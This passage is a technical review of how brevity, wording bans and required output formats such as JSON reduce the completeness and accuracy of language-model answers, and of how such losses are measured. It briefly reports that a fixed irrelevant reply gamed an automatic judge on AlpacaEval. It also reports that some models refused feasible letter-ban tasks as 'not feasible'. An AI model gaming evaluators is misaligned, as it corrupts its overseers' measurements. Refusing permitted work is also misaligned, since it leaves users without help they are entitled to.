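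For Llama-3.1-8B, comprehensiveness scores fell by 27% in the human ratings, 23.4% with the pairwise judge and 3.5% with the independent judge. Across three models, the information scores fell by 16% to 44% and the presentation scores by 7% to 29%. The researchers argue that a preference for long or well-formatted answers alone would have lowered both groups of scores equally.

The ratings are good evidence of a real loss, but they do not separate content from style well enough to support that argument. Raters could still see which answer was longer. Leaving things out does not make the remaining statements false, yet correctness scores fell by 6% to 22%, so a rater's general impression may have affected all the scores. Conciseness scores also fell, even though the restricted answers were usually shorter. The rating instructions described a short answer with little in it as "empty, not concise",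 so conciseness was partly a measure of content.

In *Say Less, Mean Better*, a human reader checked an automatic judge by going through 96 answers without seeing its labels. The reader and the judge agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer broke off early, with a kappa of 0.97. Kappa was only 0.26 on whether an answer left out something the user had requested, and the judge reported too many omissions.

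Fox and colleagues' judges mostly made the opposite error, flagging work as missing when it was there, so a developer can't assume which way a judge will err. False alarms that are equally common under both prompts largely cancel out in the paired difference, but if they are more common for shorter answers, the comparison will show a loss that didn't happen. A person should therefore read a sample of answers from both conditions, including some that the judge marked complete.

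#### Length-controlled win rates

A *win rate* is the share of comparisons that a model wins against a fixed opponent. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, used GPT-4 Turbo both as the opponent and as the basis for the judge. Its win rates depended heavily on the length of the answers. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers is 50% by definition. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that this fell to 22.9% when they asked the model to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

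Their remedy was to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They first fitted a statistical model to the judge's verdicts:

probability of winning = logistic(model term + φ × length difference + instruction term)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model term represents how good the model is overall, and the instruction term accounts for the model doing better on some instructions than others. The coefficient φ (phi) estimates how strongly length affects the judge's preference, and this effect levels off when the length difference is very large. Setting the length difference to zero gives the length-controlled win rate.

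With this correction, the concise version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% and the detailed version scored 51.6%. The correlation with the rankings from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), where people vote between two models' answers, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

That makes the method useful for comparing models that tend to write answers of different lengths, but poorly suited to measuring leakage. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to be brief lowered its score by 27 points, and the correction removed 19 points of that drop. Some of those 19 points may have reflected information that the concise answers lacked. The formula can't separate the effect of missing information from the effect of length, because it attributes to length anything that usually varies with it.

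Dubois and colleagues demonstrated the problem by deliberately cutting most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the opponent's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but a simple length correction raised it to 25.9%. They then limited how much the formula could attribute to length, which lowered the win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

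*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the estimate also needs both long and short answers from each model. If a new instruction makes nearly every answer short, the formula has to extrapolate how well the model would have done with longer ones.

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), a single fixed reply unrelated to the instructions achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval. The official leaderboard last changed in December 2024 and includes none of the frontier models released in 2026, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary page by the software vendor Klu. Researchers still report AlpacaEval results, as in *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on preference training.

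The idea behind it has lasted better. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied the same approach to human votes, adding terms for headings, bold text and lists as well as length. Length had by far the largest effect. They acknowledge that longer answers may also be better, and the method cannot separate the two effects. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes similar corrections in a leaderboard from September 2025, and in May 2026 Arena added terms for two newly discovered biases in its votes.

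### How a real loss escapes a small test

Suppose a developer runs 200 tasks with and without an instruction to be brief. A task counts as complete if the answer contains every required item. The model completes 160 tasks without the instruction and 150 with it.

| | Complete with new prompt | Incomplete with new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete with old prompt** | 142 | 18 |
| **Incomplete with old prompt** | 8 | 32 |

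The model lost 18 tasks and gained 8, so leakage is (8 − 18) ÷ 200 = −0.05, a loss of five percentage points. The exact paired test, also known as McNemar's exact test, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. It uses only the 26 tasks whose result changed. If the instruction had no effect, each of those changes would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and the chance of eight or fewer gains would be about 0.038. Doubling that to allow for an equally large difference in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.08.

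At the usual threshold of 0.05, the developer would report no significant loss. But the results are compatible with anything from almost no loss to a loss of about ten points, so they don't show that the instruction is harmless. Ignoring the pairing would weaken the test further, giving a p-value between 0.2 and 0.3.

Suppose the developer runs 800 tasks and the rates stay the same, so the model loses 72 tasks and gains 32. Leakage is still −0.05, but the p-value falls to about 0.0001, and the plausible range narrows to a loss of 2.5 to 7.5 points. If those are the true rates, the developer will find a significant loss only about 40% of the time with 200 tasks, but more than 95% of the time with 800.

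Smaller losses are even easier to miss. If the model had newly failed 16 of the 200 tasks and newly passed 10, its score would have dropped three points, with a p-value of about 0.33. Anthropic missed a drop of about that size in its first evaluations of its length limits.

A developer who runs the same 200 tasks four times still has a sample of 200 tasks. Repeated runs reduce the random variation within each task, but they don't provide information about kinds of request that the set leaves out. The developer should average the runs for each task, then compare each task's average with and without the style change.

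It is best to decide before the test how large a loss would be acceptable, and to choose the number of tasks accordingly. If about 13% of tasks change their result, as in this example, measuring leakage to within two percentage points takes roughly 1,250 tasks. A developer who can't run that many can get more information from each task by scoring the share of required items the model completes. This score also captures a drop from ten functions to seven, which a count of completed tasks would miss because both answers are incomplete.

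## Asking for brevity, tone or wording in the prompt

The easiest way to change a model's style is to add a sentence to the prompt. In some studies, such a sentence removed about half of an answer's claims. In others, it made almost no difference or raised accuracy. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies used different tasks and measured different things.

### Small bans on explanatory answers

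The largest losses come from a test in which Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues added small prohibitions to 40 ordinary requests, such as "Explain gradient descent in simple terms" or a comparison of Python and JavaScript. Each prohibition was a sentence or two at the end of the request. A judge model then rated the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side for comprehensiveness, each on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives the average change in that rating for four of the seven models, with GPT-4o as the judge.

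| Ban | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | −31% | −71% | −24% | −42% |
| Colons | −28% | −44% | −17% | −30% |
| Semicolons | −26% | −42% | −13% | −33% |
| Bullet points and lists | −17% | −18% | −3% | −15% |
| The word "the" | −24% | −51% | −20% | −32% |
| Connecting words such as "however" | −23% | −37% | −16% | −27% |
| Commas and colons | −32% | −71% | −35% | −41% |
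| Commas and lists | −27% | −51% | −11% | −27% |
| **Average** | −26% | −48% | −17% | −31% |

The other three models lost 35% to 38%. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, lost more than the Llama model about a ninth of its size. The paper reports an overall range of 14% to 48%, where the 14% is Mistral's average when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

A 26% lower rating does not mean that 26% of the content is missing. Llama's average rating fell from 8.9 to 6.6, and the judge's scoring guide describes 6 to 7 as good coverage with reasonable depth, which would satisfy many readers. Qwen's average fell from 9.0 to 4.7, which the guide describes as covering the basics without enough detail.

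Banning semicolons harmed Llama's answers almost as much as banning colons, even though good prose rarely needs a semicolon. Banning lists did the least harm in all four models, although it restricts the layout of an answer more than any other ban. Answers were fuller when both lists and commas were banned than when only commas were.

One possible reason is that only the list ban also included an instruction about what to write: "Write only in flowing prose paragraphs." The other bans named something to avoid without specifying what kind of answer the user wanted. The experiment did not test the prose instruction separately, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

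### Everyday instructions

Few people ask for an answer without commas, so Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues repeated the test on two of the models with four instructions that companies might use.

| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a strictly professional and formal tone | −13% | −20% |
| Don't open with a pleasantry such as "Certainly!" | −18% | −40% |
| Hedge claims with words such as "may" and "might" | −26% | −27% |
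| Use plain language, without jargon or complex sentences | −33% | −50% |

The researchers regard these losses as clean, except for the plain-language result, because the other instructions don't limit the length or content of the answer.

That is true of the wording, but the rule against pleasantries could also imply a request for brevity. It told the model to start directly with the first substantive sentence, and people who write that often want a short answer. The hedging result has a different weakness, because a judge may find an answer full of "may" and "might" less useful even if it makes the same points. The researchers counted surviving claims only for the bans on punctuation, words and lists.

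Their explanation for the pleasantry result is that an opening such as "Certainly!" triggers a learned pattern of writing a long, structured answer, so a model that cannot write the opening does not start the pattern. One of their own examples counts against this. Qwen used no pleasantry when asked, without restrictions, how vaccines work. It began "Vaccines work by stimulating the immune system" and went on for 402 words in seven numbered steps.

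A direct test would leave the prompt unchanged and supply the first few words of the answer, without a pleasantry. If the answers stayed long, the shortening would be due to the instruction rather than the missing pleasantry.

### Does the model plan a smaller answer?

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that a ban in the prompt leads a model to plan a small answer before it starts writing, even though it could write a full one. They call this a planning failure. Some parts of their argument are stronger than others.

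#### Rewriting brings back most of the length

The two-pass test covered bans on commas and on the word "the". Rewriting an unrestricted answer to obey the ban restored nearly all of the lost length for Llama and a good part of it for Qwen. Mistral recovered almost as well as Llama, keeping 91% of its normal length after rewriting, compared with 52% when it obeyed the ban from the start.

Qwen answered the vaccine question in 402 words with no word restriction, but in a single paragraph of 55 words when it had to avoid "the" from the start. When it rewrote the unrestricted answer to avoid "the", it produced 323 words and kept all seven steps.

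The test shows that the models could write fuller answers under the ban, although Qwen's rewritten answers without commas kept only 40% of the original length. It is weaker evidence about planning, because composing an answer while watching for a forbidden word may be harder than doing one job after the other, and two passes would also help with that. The rewriting prompt also included a request to stay comprehensive. Adding the same request to the single-pass prompt would show how much of the recovery came from it.

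#### Full answers without commas are not strange text

To test whether models might avoid long prose without commas because it is so unusual, the researchers measured its perplexity using the base version of each model, before instruction tuning. Perplexity is higher when a text is harder for the model to predict. The rewritten answers had 1.15 times the perplexity of the unrestricted ones for Llama and 1.51 times for Mistral, so the full answers without commas were fairly normal text for these two models. For Qwen the ratio was 2.54, which fits its weaker recovery.

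Qwen's short answers also had a higher perplexity (5.6) than its long rewritten ones (5.1), which they call their strongest evidence that the model was not just drifting towards the most likely text. But perplexity is an average over words, and the first words are usually the hardest to predict. A 55-word answer has fewer later words to bring its average down, so a 323-word answer tends to have a lower perplexity.

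#### The model's internal state predicts the length

The researchers fitted a linear formula to predict the answer's length from each model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. They used 40 requests in three versions: unrestricted, without commas and without "the". Across five tuned models, the formula explained between 51% and 94% of the variation in length. For two base models, it did worse than always guessing the average length.

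A formula that only detected the ban could do the same. That would also explain why the predictions were generally better for models whose answers got worse by more, and why they failed in base models, where the ban changes little. The base models also had only 30 examples each, compared with 120 for the tuned models.

In Qwen, the formula already explained 77% of the variation at the first layer the researchers examined. The model has done very little processing by then, so the formula was probably detecting the words of the ban rather than a plan. Fitting it only to prompts that contain the same ban would show whether it can detect a plan, because the presence of the ban could no longer explain any of the variation.

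The bans also changed how Llama opened its answers, from its usual bold heading to a plain sentence. This fits the idea that the model commits early to a different kind of answer, but the evidence comes from only five requests and two bans.

#### Base models lost less

If the habit comes from tuning, base models should lose little under the same bans. On average, Qwen's base model improved by 7%, Llama's lost 8% and Mistral's lost 11%. The tuned versions lost 48%, 26% and 17%, respectively.

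The difference between base and tuned models is large for Qwen but modest for Mistral. Mistral's base model did worse under seven of the eight bans, which looks more like a small steady loss than noise. Llama's base model lost 23% when it had to avoid "the", about as much as the tuned version. The base models also started from ratings of about 6, so they had less to lose. A model that ignores a ban loses nothing from it, and the paper reports compliance rates for two tuned models but no base models.

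Together, the experiments support fairly well the claims that these models could have written fuller answers under the bans and that tuning made the losses larger. They do not establish that a model fixes the size of its answer before it starts writing.

### Newer models and other kinds of task

All seven tuned models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The only commercial one is GPT-4o-mini, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was used only as a judge. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on 2026 frontier models.

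The closest test bans individual letters. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), GPT-5.2 failed 493 of these tests, 443 of them by replying that the ban was not feasible. GPT-5.5 failed 58, again mostly by refusing, and Claude Opus 4.7 failed 146, usually by using the letter anyway. Newer models may handle awkward wording rules better, though some still respond by not doing the task. These counts don't show how much content the successful answers lost.

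The main experiment used questions that invite a long explanation. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also tried three of the bans on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that includes mathematics, reasoning and code. Llama's ratings fell by 17% overall and Qwen's by 41%. On coding questions, Llama's fell by 16% and Qwen's by 48%. On mathematics, Qwen's fell by 51%, while Llama's rose by 3%, perhaps because its answers there were already short and formulaic.

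However, the judge rated comprehensiveness even for code, so a program can get a lower rating for losing its commentary while still passing every test. The judge's usefulness rating is not much of a check on this, because the two ratings rose and fell almost exactly together. For a developer who wants working code or a correct figure, these results are a reason to test whether style instructions do harm, but they don't show how much.

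### When brevity costs little

A plain request for concise answers did much less harm in a study that scored correctness. Morishige and Koshihara (2025), in *Ensuring Reproducibility in Generative AI Systems for General Use Cases*, wrote 80 everyday tasks in English and Japanese, including drafting text, writing code and looking things up. Three small OpenAI models did each task with and without the line "Please write as concisely as possible." A judge model compared each answer with a reference answer and scored its correctness out of 100. Adding the line lowered the score by 1.7 points on average, and by 1.2 to 2.1 points depending on the model.

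The actual loss of content may be larger than measured, because the judge saw one answer at a time, which tends to miss moderate losses. The style pressure was also mild. Conciseness scores rose only from 45 to 57 out of 100, so the models may have cut some padding and kept nearly everything else. A strict word limit could make them drop far more content.

A second study, *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026), helps show where the limit lies by testing the popular trick of making models talk like cavemen to save tokens. In the mildest version, the model had to drop words such as "the" and "of" but still show each step of its reasoning. In the strictest, the whole reply had to fit in 15 tokens. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

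| Model | Full sentences | Clipped steps | 15 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 95.6% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.9% | 96.3% | 69.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.1% | 95.9% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.1% | 97.4% | 38.5% |

The four commercial models stayed accurate when writing in fragments, as long as they wrote out the steps. They failed many more problems when they had no room for the steps. GPT-5.4, which can reason without showing its steps, lost the least accuracy. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, which needed little visible reasoning, all four did slightly better answering in 15 tokens than in full sentences.

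Smaller models were less reliable. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 10 points on the mathematics problems even with clipped steps. The results may describe slightly older models than the names suggest, because the paper's list of versions gives a date of August 2025 for "GPT-5.4" and September 2025 for "Claude Sonnet 4.6".

Rules about wording could lower accuracy more than a length limit did. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to answer easy science questions without verbs, its accuracy fell from 97% to 49%, whereas with a 15-token limit it was 95%. Some of the verbless answers may have been correct but in a form that the scoring software could not read.

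Clipped answers can also keep the correct final answer but lose the rest of the response. Adeyemi and colleagues used another model to check whether each clipped answer and its full version implied each other. Across six models, 52% of all clipped answers were correct but failed this check. In one example, an explanation that cited the passage was reduced to "Yes." A person who has to check the reasoning needs that explanation, even if a program that reads only the final answer does not. The researchers warn that their check measures differences in text and does not prove that facts were lost, and they make no claim about long answers.

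This helps explain why the losses are small here but large with the bans. A model can keep the right answer while dropping most of the explanation, which barely changes a correctness score but sharply lowers a comprehensiveness rating.

### Hakim's 26 points

The strongest result in favour of brevity is the gain Hakim reports for large models, from 40.2% to 66.5%. He concludes that large models make mistakes because they write too much.

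However, he tested only the 115 problems on which small models had beaten large ones, and the large models' poor results on those problems were partly bad luck. When an experimenter picks out unusually bad results and measures again under new conditions, the results tend to improve whether or not the change helped. This effect, called *regression to the mean*, misleads researchers in many fields. *Regression to the mean continues to confuse people* (2018) discusses a published study that credited a health programme with improvements without allowing for this effect.

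Suppose a model would solve each of 1,000 problems under 80% of reasonable wordings, and with one wording it fails 200 of them. If an experimenter rewords those 200 in any harmless way, the model should solve about 160. Its accuracy on the chosen problems rises from zero to 80%, even though the model itself has not improved.

A control group normally guards against regression to the mean, because it improves by luck as well. Hakim's control could not, because it reused the prompts he had used to choose the problems, and he ran the models with no randomness. The models should therefore have repeated their earlier mistakes, and only the new prompts gave them another chance to get the problems right. The effect is smaller in his study than in the example, since he chose problems by the average results of many models, and averaging removes some of the luck. But it still biases the results toward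 his finding. The small models, which he had in effect chosen for doing well, lost 3 points with the brief prompt, as regression to the mean would also predict.

The brief prompts also changed the format of the answers. For multiple-choice questions, the control prompt gave the question followed by "Answer:", while the brief prompt asked for "just the letter" and one sentence of explanation. The software marked a reply wrong if it could not find a letter in it, so some of the improvement may come from replies that were easier for the software to read. Hakim checked 200 random replies and found that the software had read 98.5% correctly. However, choosing problems that large models seemed to fail would also collect the cases in which the software had misread the models' replies.

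Adeyemi and colleagues found this kind of error on one of the same benchmarks. Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model from Google, appeared to gain 35 points on science questions when it wrote in clipped phrases, but the software had found an answer in only 49% of its ordinary replies, compared with 88% of the clipped ones.

The results for each benchmark fit this explanation. The gap between small and large models closed by 34 to 53 points on the three multiple-choice sets and by 21 points on mathematics. It did not close on the yes-or-no reading questions, where the control prompt already limited the answer to "Yes" or "No" and the "brief" prompt called for a longer answer that included a reason. Hakim suggests instead that those questions need more elaboration.

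Large models also scored 61.7% when they had to give the answer with no reasoning. This was 5 points below the brief condition but more than 21 points above the control, so most of the gain did not depend on reasoning more concisely.

Hakim says his estimate of how far the gap closed is an upper bound, because the large models he retested were especially prone to the problem. A fairer test would run the brief prompt on all 1,485 problems, or add a prompt that fixes the answer's format without limiting its length. Adeyemi and colleagues came close to the first test, using the same five benchmarks without selecting problems by difficulty. On mathematics, clipped steps changed the commercial models' scores by between -0.6 and +4.1 points. Long answers may well cause some mistakes, but users should not expect a 26-point gain from asking for shorter ones.

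### Asking for an answer that is both short and complete

An obvious safeguard is to ask for completeness and brevity together. *Say Less, Mean Better* tests such a prompt on three small open models. The instruction was to address every part of the request, finish everything they started, keep the answer within about 200 words, and plan it so that everything would fit.

On 330 questions, the instruction cut the number of tokens by 45%. A judge model marked 22.0% of the answers incomplete, up from 14.7% without the instruction, or about 72 more answers out of 990. Fewer answers broke off mid-sentence (0.6%, down from 5.7%), so the increase must come from answers that finished properly but seemed to leave something out.

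The size of the increase is uncertain because this judge tended to over-report missing content. If it did so more often for short answers, some of the increase is not real. The test also had no version of the prompt that asked for 200 words without asking the model to address every part, so it is unclear how many omissions that clause prevented, if any.

The experiment does show that it is better to tell a model about a limit than to stop it early. In another condition, the software gave no instruction but pushed the model to end at the next complete sentence once its answer had grown long. This saved only 20% of the tokens, and the judge marked 21.7% of the answers incomplete. The instruction saved more than twice as much with about the same rate of apparent omissions, presumably because a model told the limit can choose what to leave out.

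A fixed length limit works badly for some questions. With the instruction and the stopping software together, Mistral-7B's answer to a programming question shrank from 784 tokens to 300, but its answer to a mathematics question grew from 183 to 260. This compares only one question of each kind, but a 200-word limit can act as a target, and it doesn't adjust for requests with many parts.

### Wording the request

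For the file of twelve functions, "keep it brief" leaves the model to decide what to cut. It is safer to specify what must stay and limit something else: "Convert all twelve functions in full. Keep any explanation to two sentences." None of these studies has tested a prompt that lists the required items. The closest evidence comes from *Say Less, Mean Better*, in which a general request for completeness did not stop the rate of apparent omissions from rising. Even so, the developer can check the answer against a list.

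It also makes sense to limit the length of the final message but not of the working that leads to it. The mathematics results from Adeyemi and colleagues support this for multi-step problems. Nobody has tested it properly for agents. Anthropic's limits in Claude Code covered both the notes between actions and the final replies, so withdrawing them did not show which limit caused the harm.

A length limit belongs in the prompt, not in the setting that caps output tokens. When Adeyemi and colleagues tested Kimi-K2.6, a reasoning model, with the caps used for the shorter styles, its hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance and at least 99% of its replies were empty. The cap would not have saved much with some other models either. Clipped answers made three of the four commercial models 1.4 to 2.4 times cheaper to run, but GPT-5.4 cost about the same because hidden reasoning made up most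 of its bill.

For tone and wording, describing the answer you want may work better than listing what to avoid. For example, "Write three or four full paragraphs in a formal tone" specifies a length, which "don't be casual" leaves open. The only evidence for this is the mild effect of the list ban, so a developer should compare both kinds of prompt before relying on it.

Two-pass generation has the best evidence of any remedy for wording rules, but that evidence is thin. It comes from ten requests, two bans and three small models, measured by a count of words. Generating the answer twice also costs more and takes longer. The method is most useful when the rule is strict and the content matters, as with a legal notice that has to hedge every claim. The second prompt should tell the model to keep every point, and the developer should compare the two versions, because a rewrite can also drop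 content. With code, the second pass should cover only the explanation, to avoid changes to functions that already work.

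## Requiring a fixed output format

A program that uses a model's answers must be able to find each piece of information in them. Developers therefore often ask for JSON, a text format that puts each piece in a named field, such as "answer": 42. Other common formats are XML, which wraps each piece in tags; Markdown, which marks headings and lists with symbols; and LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents. Requiring a format lowered models' accuracy by more than 10 points in some experiments and didn't lower it in others, though the format shouldn't affect whether an answer is correct.

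### Two places where a format can do harm

Asking for a fixed format in the prompt can itself make a model perform worse. A model that has to put its reasoning in a JSON field may reason more briefly than it would in ordinary text, or fill in the answer before working the problem out.

The loss can also come from *constrained decoding*, in which software blocks every token that would break the format. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The software sets the forbidden ones to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1:

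p′(x) = p(x) × v(x) ÷ Z

Here p(x) is the model's own probability for token x, given everything written so far. The value v(x) is 1 if the format allows x and 0 otherwise, and Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose a field must contain a number, and the model gives "12" a probability of 0.5, "15" 0.3 and the word "about" 0.2. Blocking "about" makes Z 0.8, so "12" rises to 0.625 and "15" to 0.375.

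Software can enforce a format by blocking any token that would break it. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this can't lower accuracy if the correct answer fits the format and the prompt and reasoning stay the same. At each step, blocking divides the probability of the correct answer by Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens. Z is never more than 1, so the probability of the correct answer can't fall. The proof covers only the final answer, and Nguyen and colleagues find that accuracy could rise or fall if the software also constrains the reasoning. The software checks only whether the next token is allowed, so it can force an opening that the model would rarely have chosen, and the rest of the answer has to follow from it.

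### How much comes from the request

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the two sources separately. They tested six open and four commercial models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing tasks. The models answered in free text and in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, with and without constrained decoding. The "format tax" is the score in free text minus the score in the required format, which is leakage with the sign reversed.

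On the three tasks with definite answers, there were 144 comparisons between the open models' fixed-format and free-text answers. Accuracy with a fixed format was significantly lower in 72 of them and significantly higher in only 4, about as many as chance would produce. Losses were common in mathematics (40 of 48 comparisons) and logic (26 of 48) but rare in science (6 of 48). The science test had only 198 questions, against 500 in each of the others, so a loss there was harder to detect.

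The table shows results for Qwen3-32B, one of the open models. The first number in each pair is the change in percentage points when the prompt only requested the format, and the second is the change when constrained decoding also enforced it.

| Task | Free text | JSON | XML | Markdown | LaTeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 52.0% | −7.1 / −7.4 | −7.4 / −7.9 | −3.7 / −6.9 | −5.1 / −5.9 |
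| Mathematics | 84.4% | −6.8 / −12.7 | −6.5 / −10.9 | −4.2 / −10.0 | −4.0 / −2.8 |
| Logic | 64.8% | −6.6 / −7.1 | −7.3 / −7.3 | −5.8 / −10.1 | −5.3 / −6.9 |

Most of this model's loss occurred even without enforcement of the format, although in mathematics constrained decoding added 4 to 6 points to the loss in three of the four formats. The other open models showed the same general pattern. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant loss, 36 already had it when the prompt only requested the format. Most of the loss remained when the prompt included examples or a full description of the format.

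Shorter reasoning may explain part of the harm. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of formatted answers were shorter than the free-text answers to the same questions. About a quarter of the answers that were correct in free text became wrong in the required format, and this share rose above 40% among the answers whose length changed most, whether they became shorter or longer. These rates overstate the harm because the researchers took one random sample per question, and some correct answers would also have become wrong on a second free-text attempt.

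Asking for a format can also change a model's answers to questions that have many valid answers. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), models were free to choose any valid answer to prompts such as naming a tree. Asking for a machine-readable format made six of the 44 models choose the most common answers more often.

Recent commercial models did much better on the three tasks with definite answers. When the prompt only requested the format, GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points on average, but Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast gained 1 to 3 points. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether special training on structured output explained the better results.

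GPT-5.4-nano still failed badly when constrained decoding enforced formats other than JSON. With XML, its math accuracy fell by 59 points. Instead of an answer, it wrote phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", similar to the placeholder comments that GPT-4 Turbo left in code.

### Recovering the lost accuracy

Two-pass generation significantly improved accuracy over a single pass in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. With two passes, Qwen3-32B scored 1 to 2 points higher than it did in free text on all three tasks. These results are stronger evidence for two passes than the recovery under word bans, because they are based on correct answers instead of length.

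However, the second pass can fail. When Qwen3-8B had only a formal description of the LaTeX format, its two-pass accuracy on logic puzzles was 36 points lower than with free text. When it also had examples, its accuracy was 3 points higher than with free text.

Hidden reasoning also lets the model solve the problem before it starts on the format. It improved accuracy in 43 of the 72 comparisons, by more on average than two passes did, but worsened it in 11. The worst results were in logic, where turning on hidden reasoning lowered Olmo3-7B's accuracy from 69% to 52% even in free text. Lee and colleagues limited each output to 8,192 tokens, so some models may have reached the limit before answering.

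Hidden reasoning did not reduce the loss in writing quality from requiring LaTeX. Asking Qwen3-32B for LaTeX lowered its writing score by 6.8 points without hidden reasoning and 8.4 points with it. Two passes reduced those losses to 0.5 and 2.6 points. The judge model gave similar scores after the researchers stripped out the LaTeX commands, so untidy markup alone doesn't explain the losses. Hidden reasoning probably didn't help because the model can use it to work out an answer in advance, but still has to write the prose in the required format. The scores don't show whether the LaTeX versions left out content or were just less well written.

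### The dispute over whether formats do harm

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of how requiring a fixed output format affects a model's performance. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, asking for JSON with specified fields cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 76% to 49%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%. On classification tasks, enforcing JSON sometimes improved accuracy, perhaps by ruling out invalid answers.

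Some losses had simple causes. When asked to join the last letters of words, GPT-3.5 Turbo put its answer before its reasoning every time JSON mode was on, so the reasoning came too late to help. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 87% to 23%, partly because software could not read 60% of its JSON answers.

In the same month, Aider's developer reported a similar loss for code. *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON* (Willison, 2024) gives the pass rates, averaged over five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 60.5% of the tasks when it returned code in Markdown and 54.1% when it put the code inside JSON. DeepSeek-Coder V2's pass rate fell from 60.6% to 51.1%, but that of the May 2024 GPT-4o barely changed. Code is awkward to put in JSON because the model has to mark every quotation mark and line break with a backslash. Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks* had earlier found that complex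 formats made GPT models write worse code and follow the format less reliably. These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

Will Kurt objected that Tam and colleagues used different prompts for free text and for JSON. In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (2025), Yuan, Zhao and colleagues therefore matched the prompts. They tested GPT-4o on eight tasks with output in the structured data formats JSON, XML and YAML, and found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

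That count makes the evidence look broader than it is. There were 24 combinations of task and format, and the researchers counted each one twice, at two thresholds for statistical significance. The format had an effect in two combinations at the stricter threshold and three at the looser one, and one of those effects was an improvement. Some of the tests were also too small to detect much. On one set of questions about computer operations, accuracy was 25% in free text and 33% in JSON, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4o also solved about 95% of the mathematics problems in any format, so these were too easy to strain it much. Small models showed an effect in 7 of 24 combinations.

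In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) argues that formats do harm when a model has little capacity to spare. Fan gave four models 100 hard mathematics problems and a long JSON form with fields for the solution, a restatement of the problem, a difficulty rating, likely mistakes, checks and an alternative method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the form. With the form, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3%. Asking for the same information in ordinary prose lowered their scores much less, to 80.7% for Haiku and 53.7% for GPT-4o-mini.

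Most of Haiku's loss came from the output limit rather than limited capacity. Half of its JSON answers hit the limit of 2,048 tokens, and raising the limit to 8,192 brought its score back up to 84%. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit, and raising it barely helped, so its loss fits Fan's explanation better.

Shortening the form also removed most of the loss. With only a reasoning field and an answer field, Haiku scored 90% and GPT-4o-mini 58%, about the same as in free text. Reasoning first and formatting afterwards also worked well, but Fan's prompt for that test used a shorter form, which may explain part of the improvement.

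The result for Sonnet is uncertain because it scored 60% and 63% in later runs with the long form, instead of 93%, while its scores under the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes this to changes in Anthropic's service, but a general change should have affected the other conditions too. Fan also found that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 91.0% of competition problems in JSON and 96.2% in free text. The two formats gave different results on only 13 problems, and the gap in scores is not statistically significant.

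#### What would reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement comes from testing different forms. Lee and colleagues used only a reasoning field and an answer field, and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost no accuracy. Fan got the same result for Haiku with a two-field form, and large losses only with the long one. Yuan and colleagues' null result also comes from a two-field form, and mostly from a strong model on fairly easy tasks. It is still unclear why many open models lose accuracy even with two fields, but training may be part of the answer. Schall and de Melo found in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* that constrained decoding often helped base models but frequently hurt instruction-tuned ones on generation tasks.

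Some of the disagreement about constrained decoding comes from how invalid answers are scored. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) blames constrained decoding for the loss of accuracy, in a chapter titled "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". But in *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation*, Deng, Kung and Peng (2025) found that it helped. Llama-3.1-8B scored 82% on GSM8K in ordinary text, 52% when it was only asked for JSON and 76% when constrained decoding enforced the format. Without enforcement, only 65% of the JSON answers were valid. If all the invalid ones were counted as wrong, about 80% of the valid ones were correct (51.8 ÷ 64.7), so most of the apparent loss came from broken JSON.

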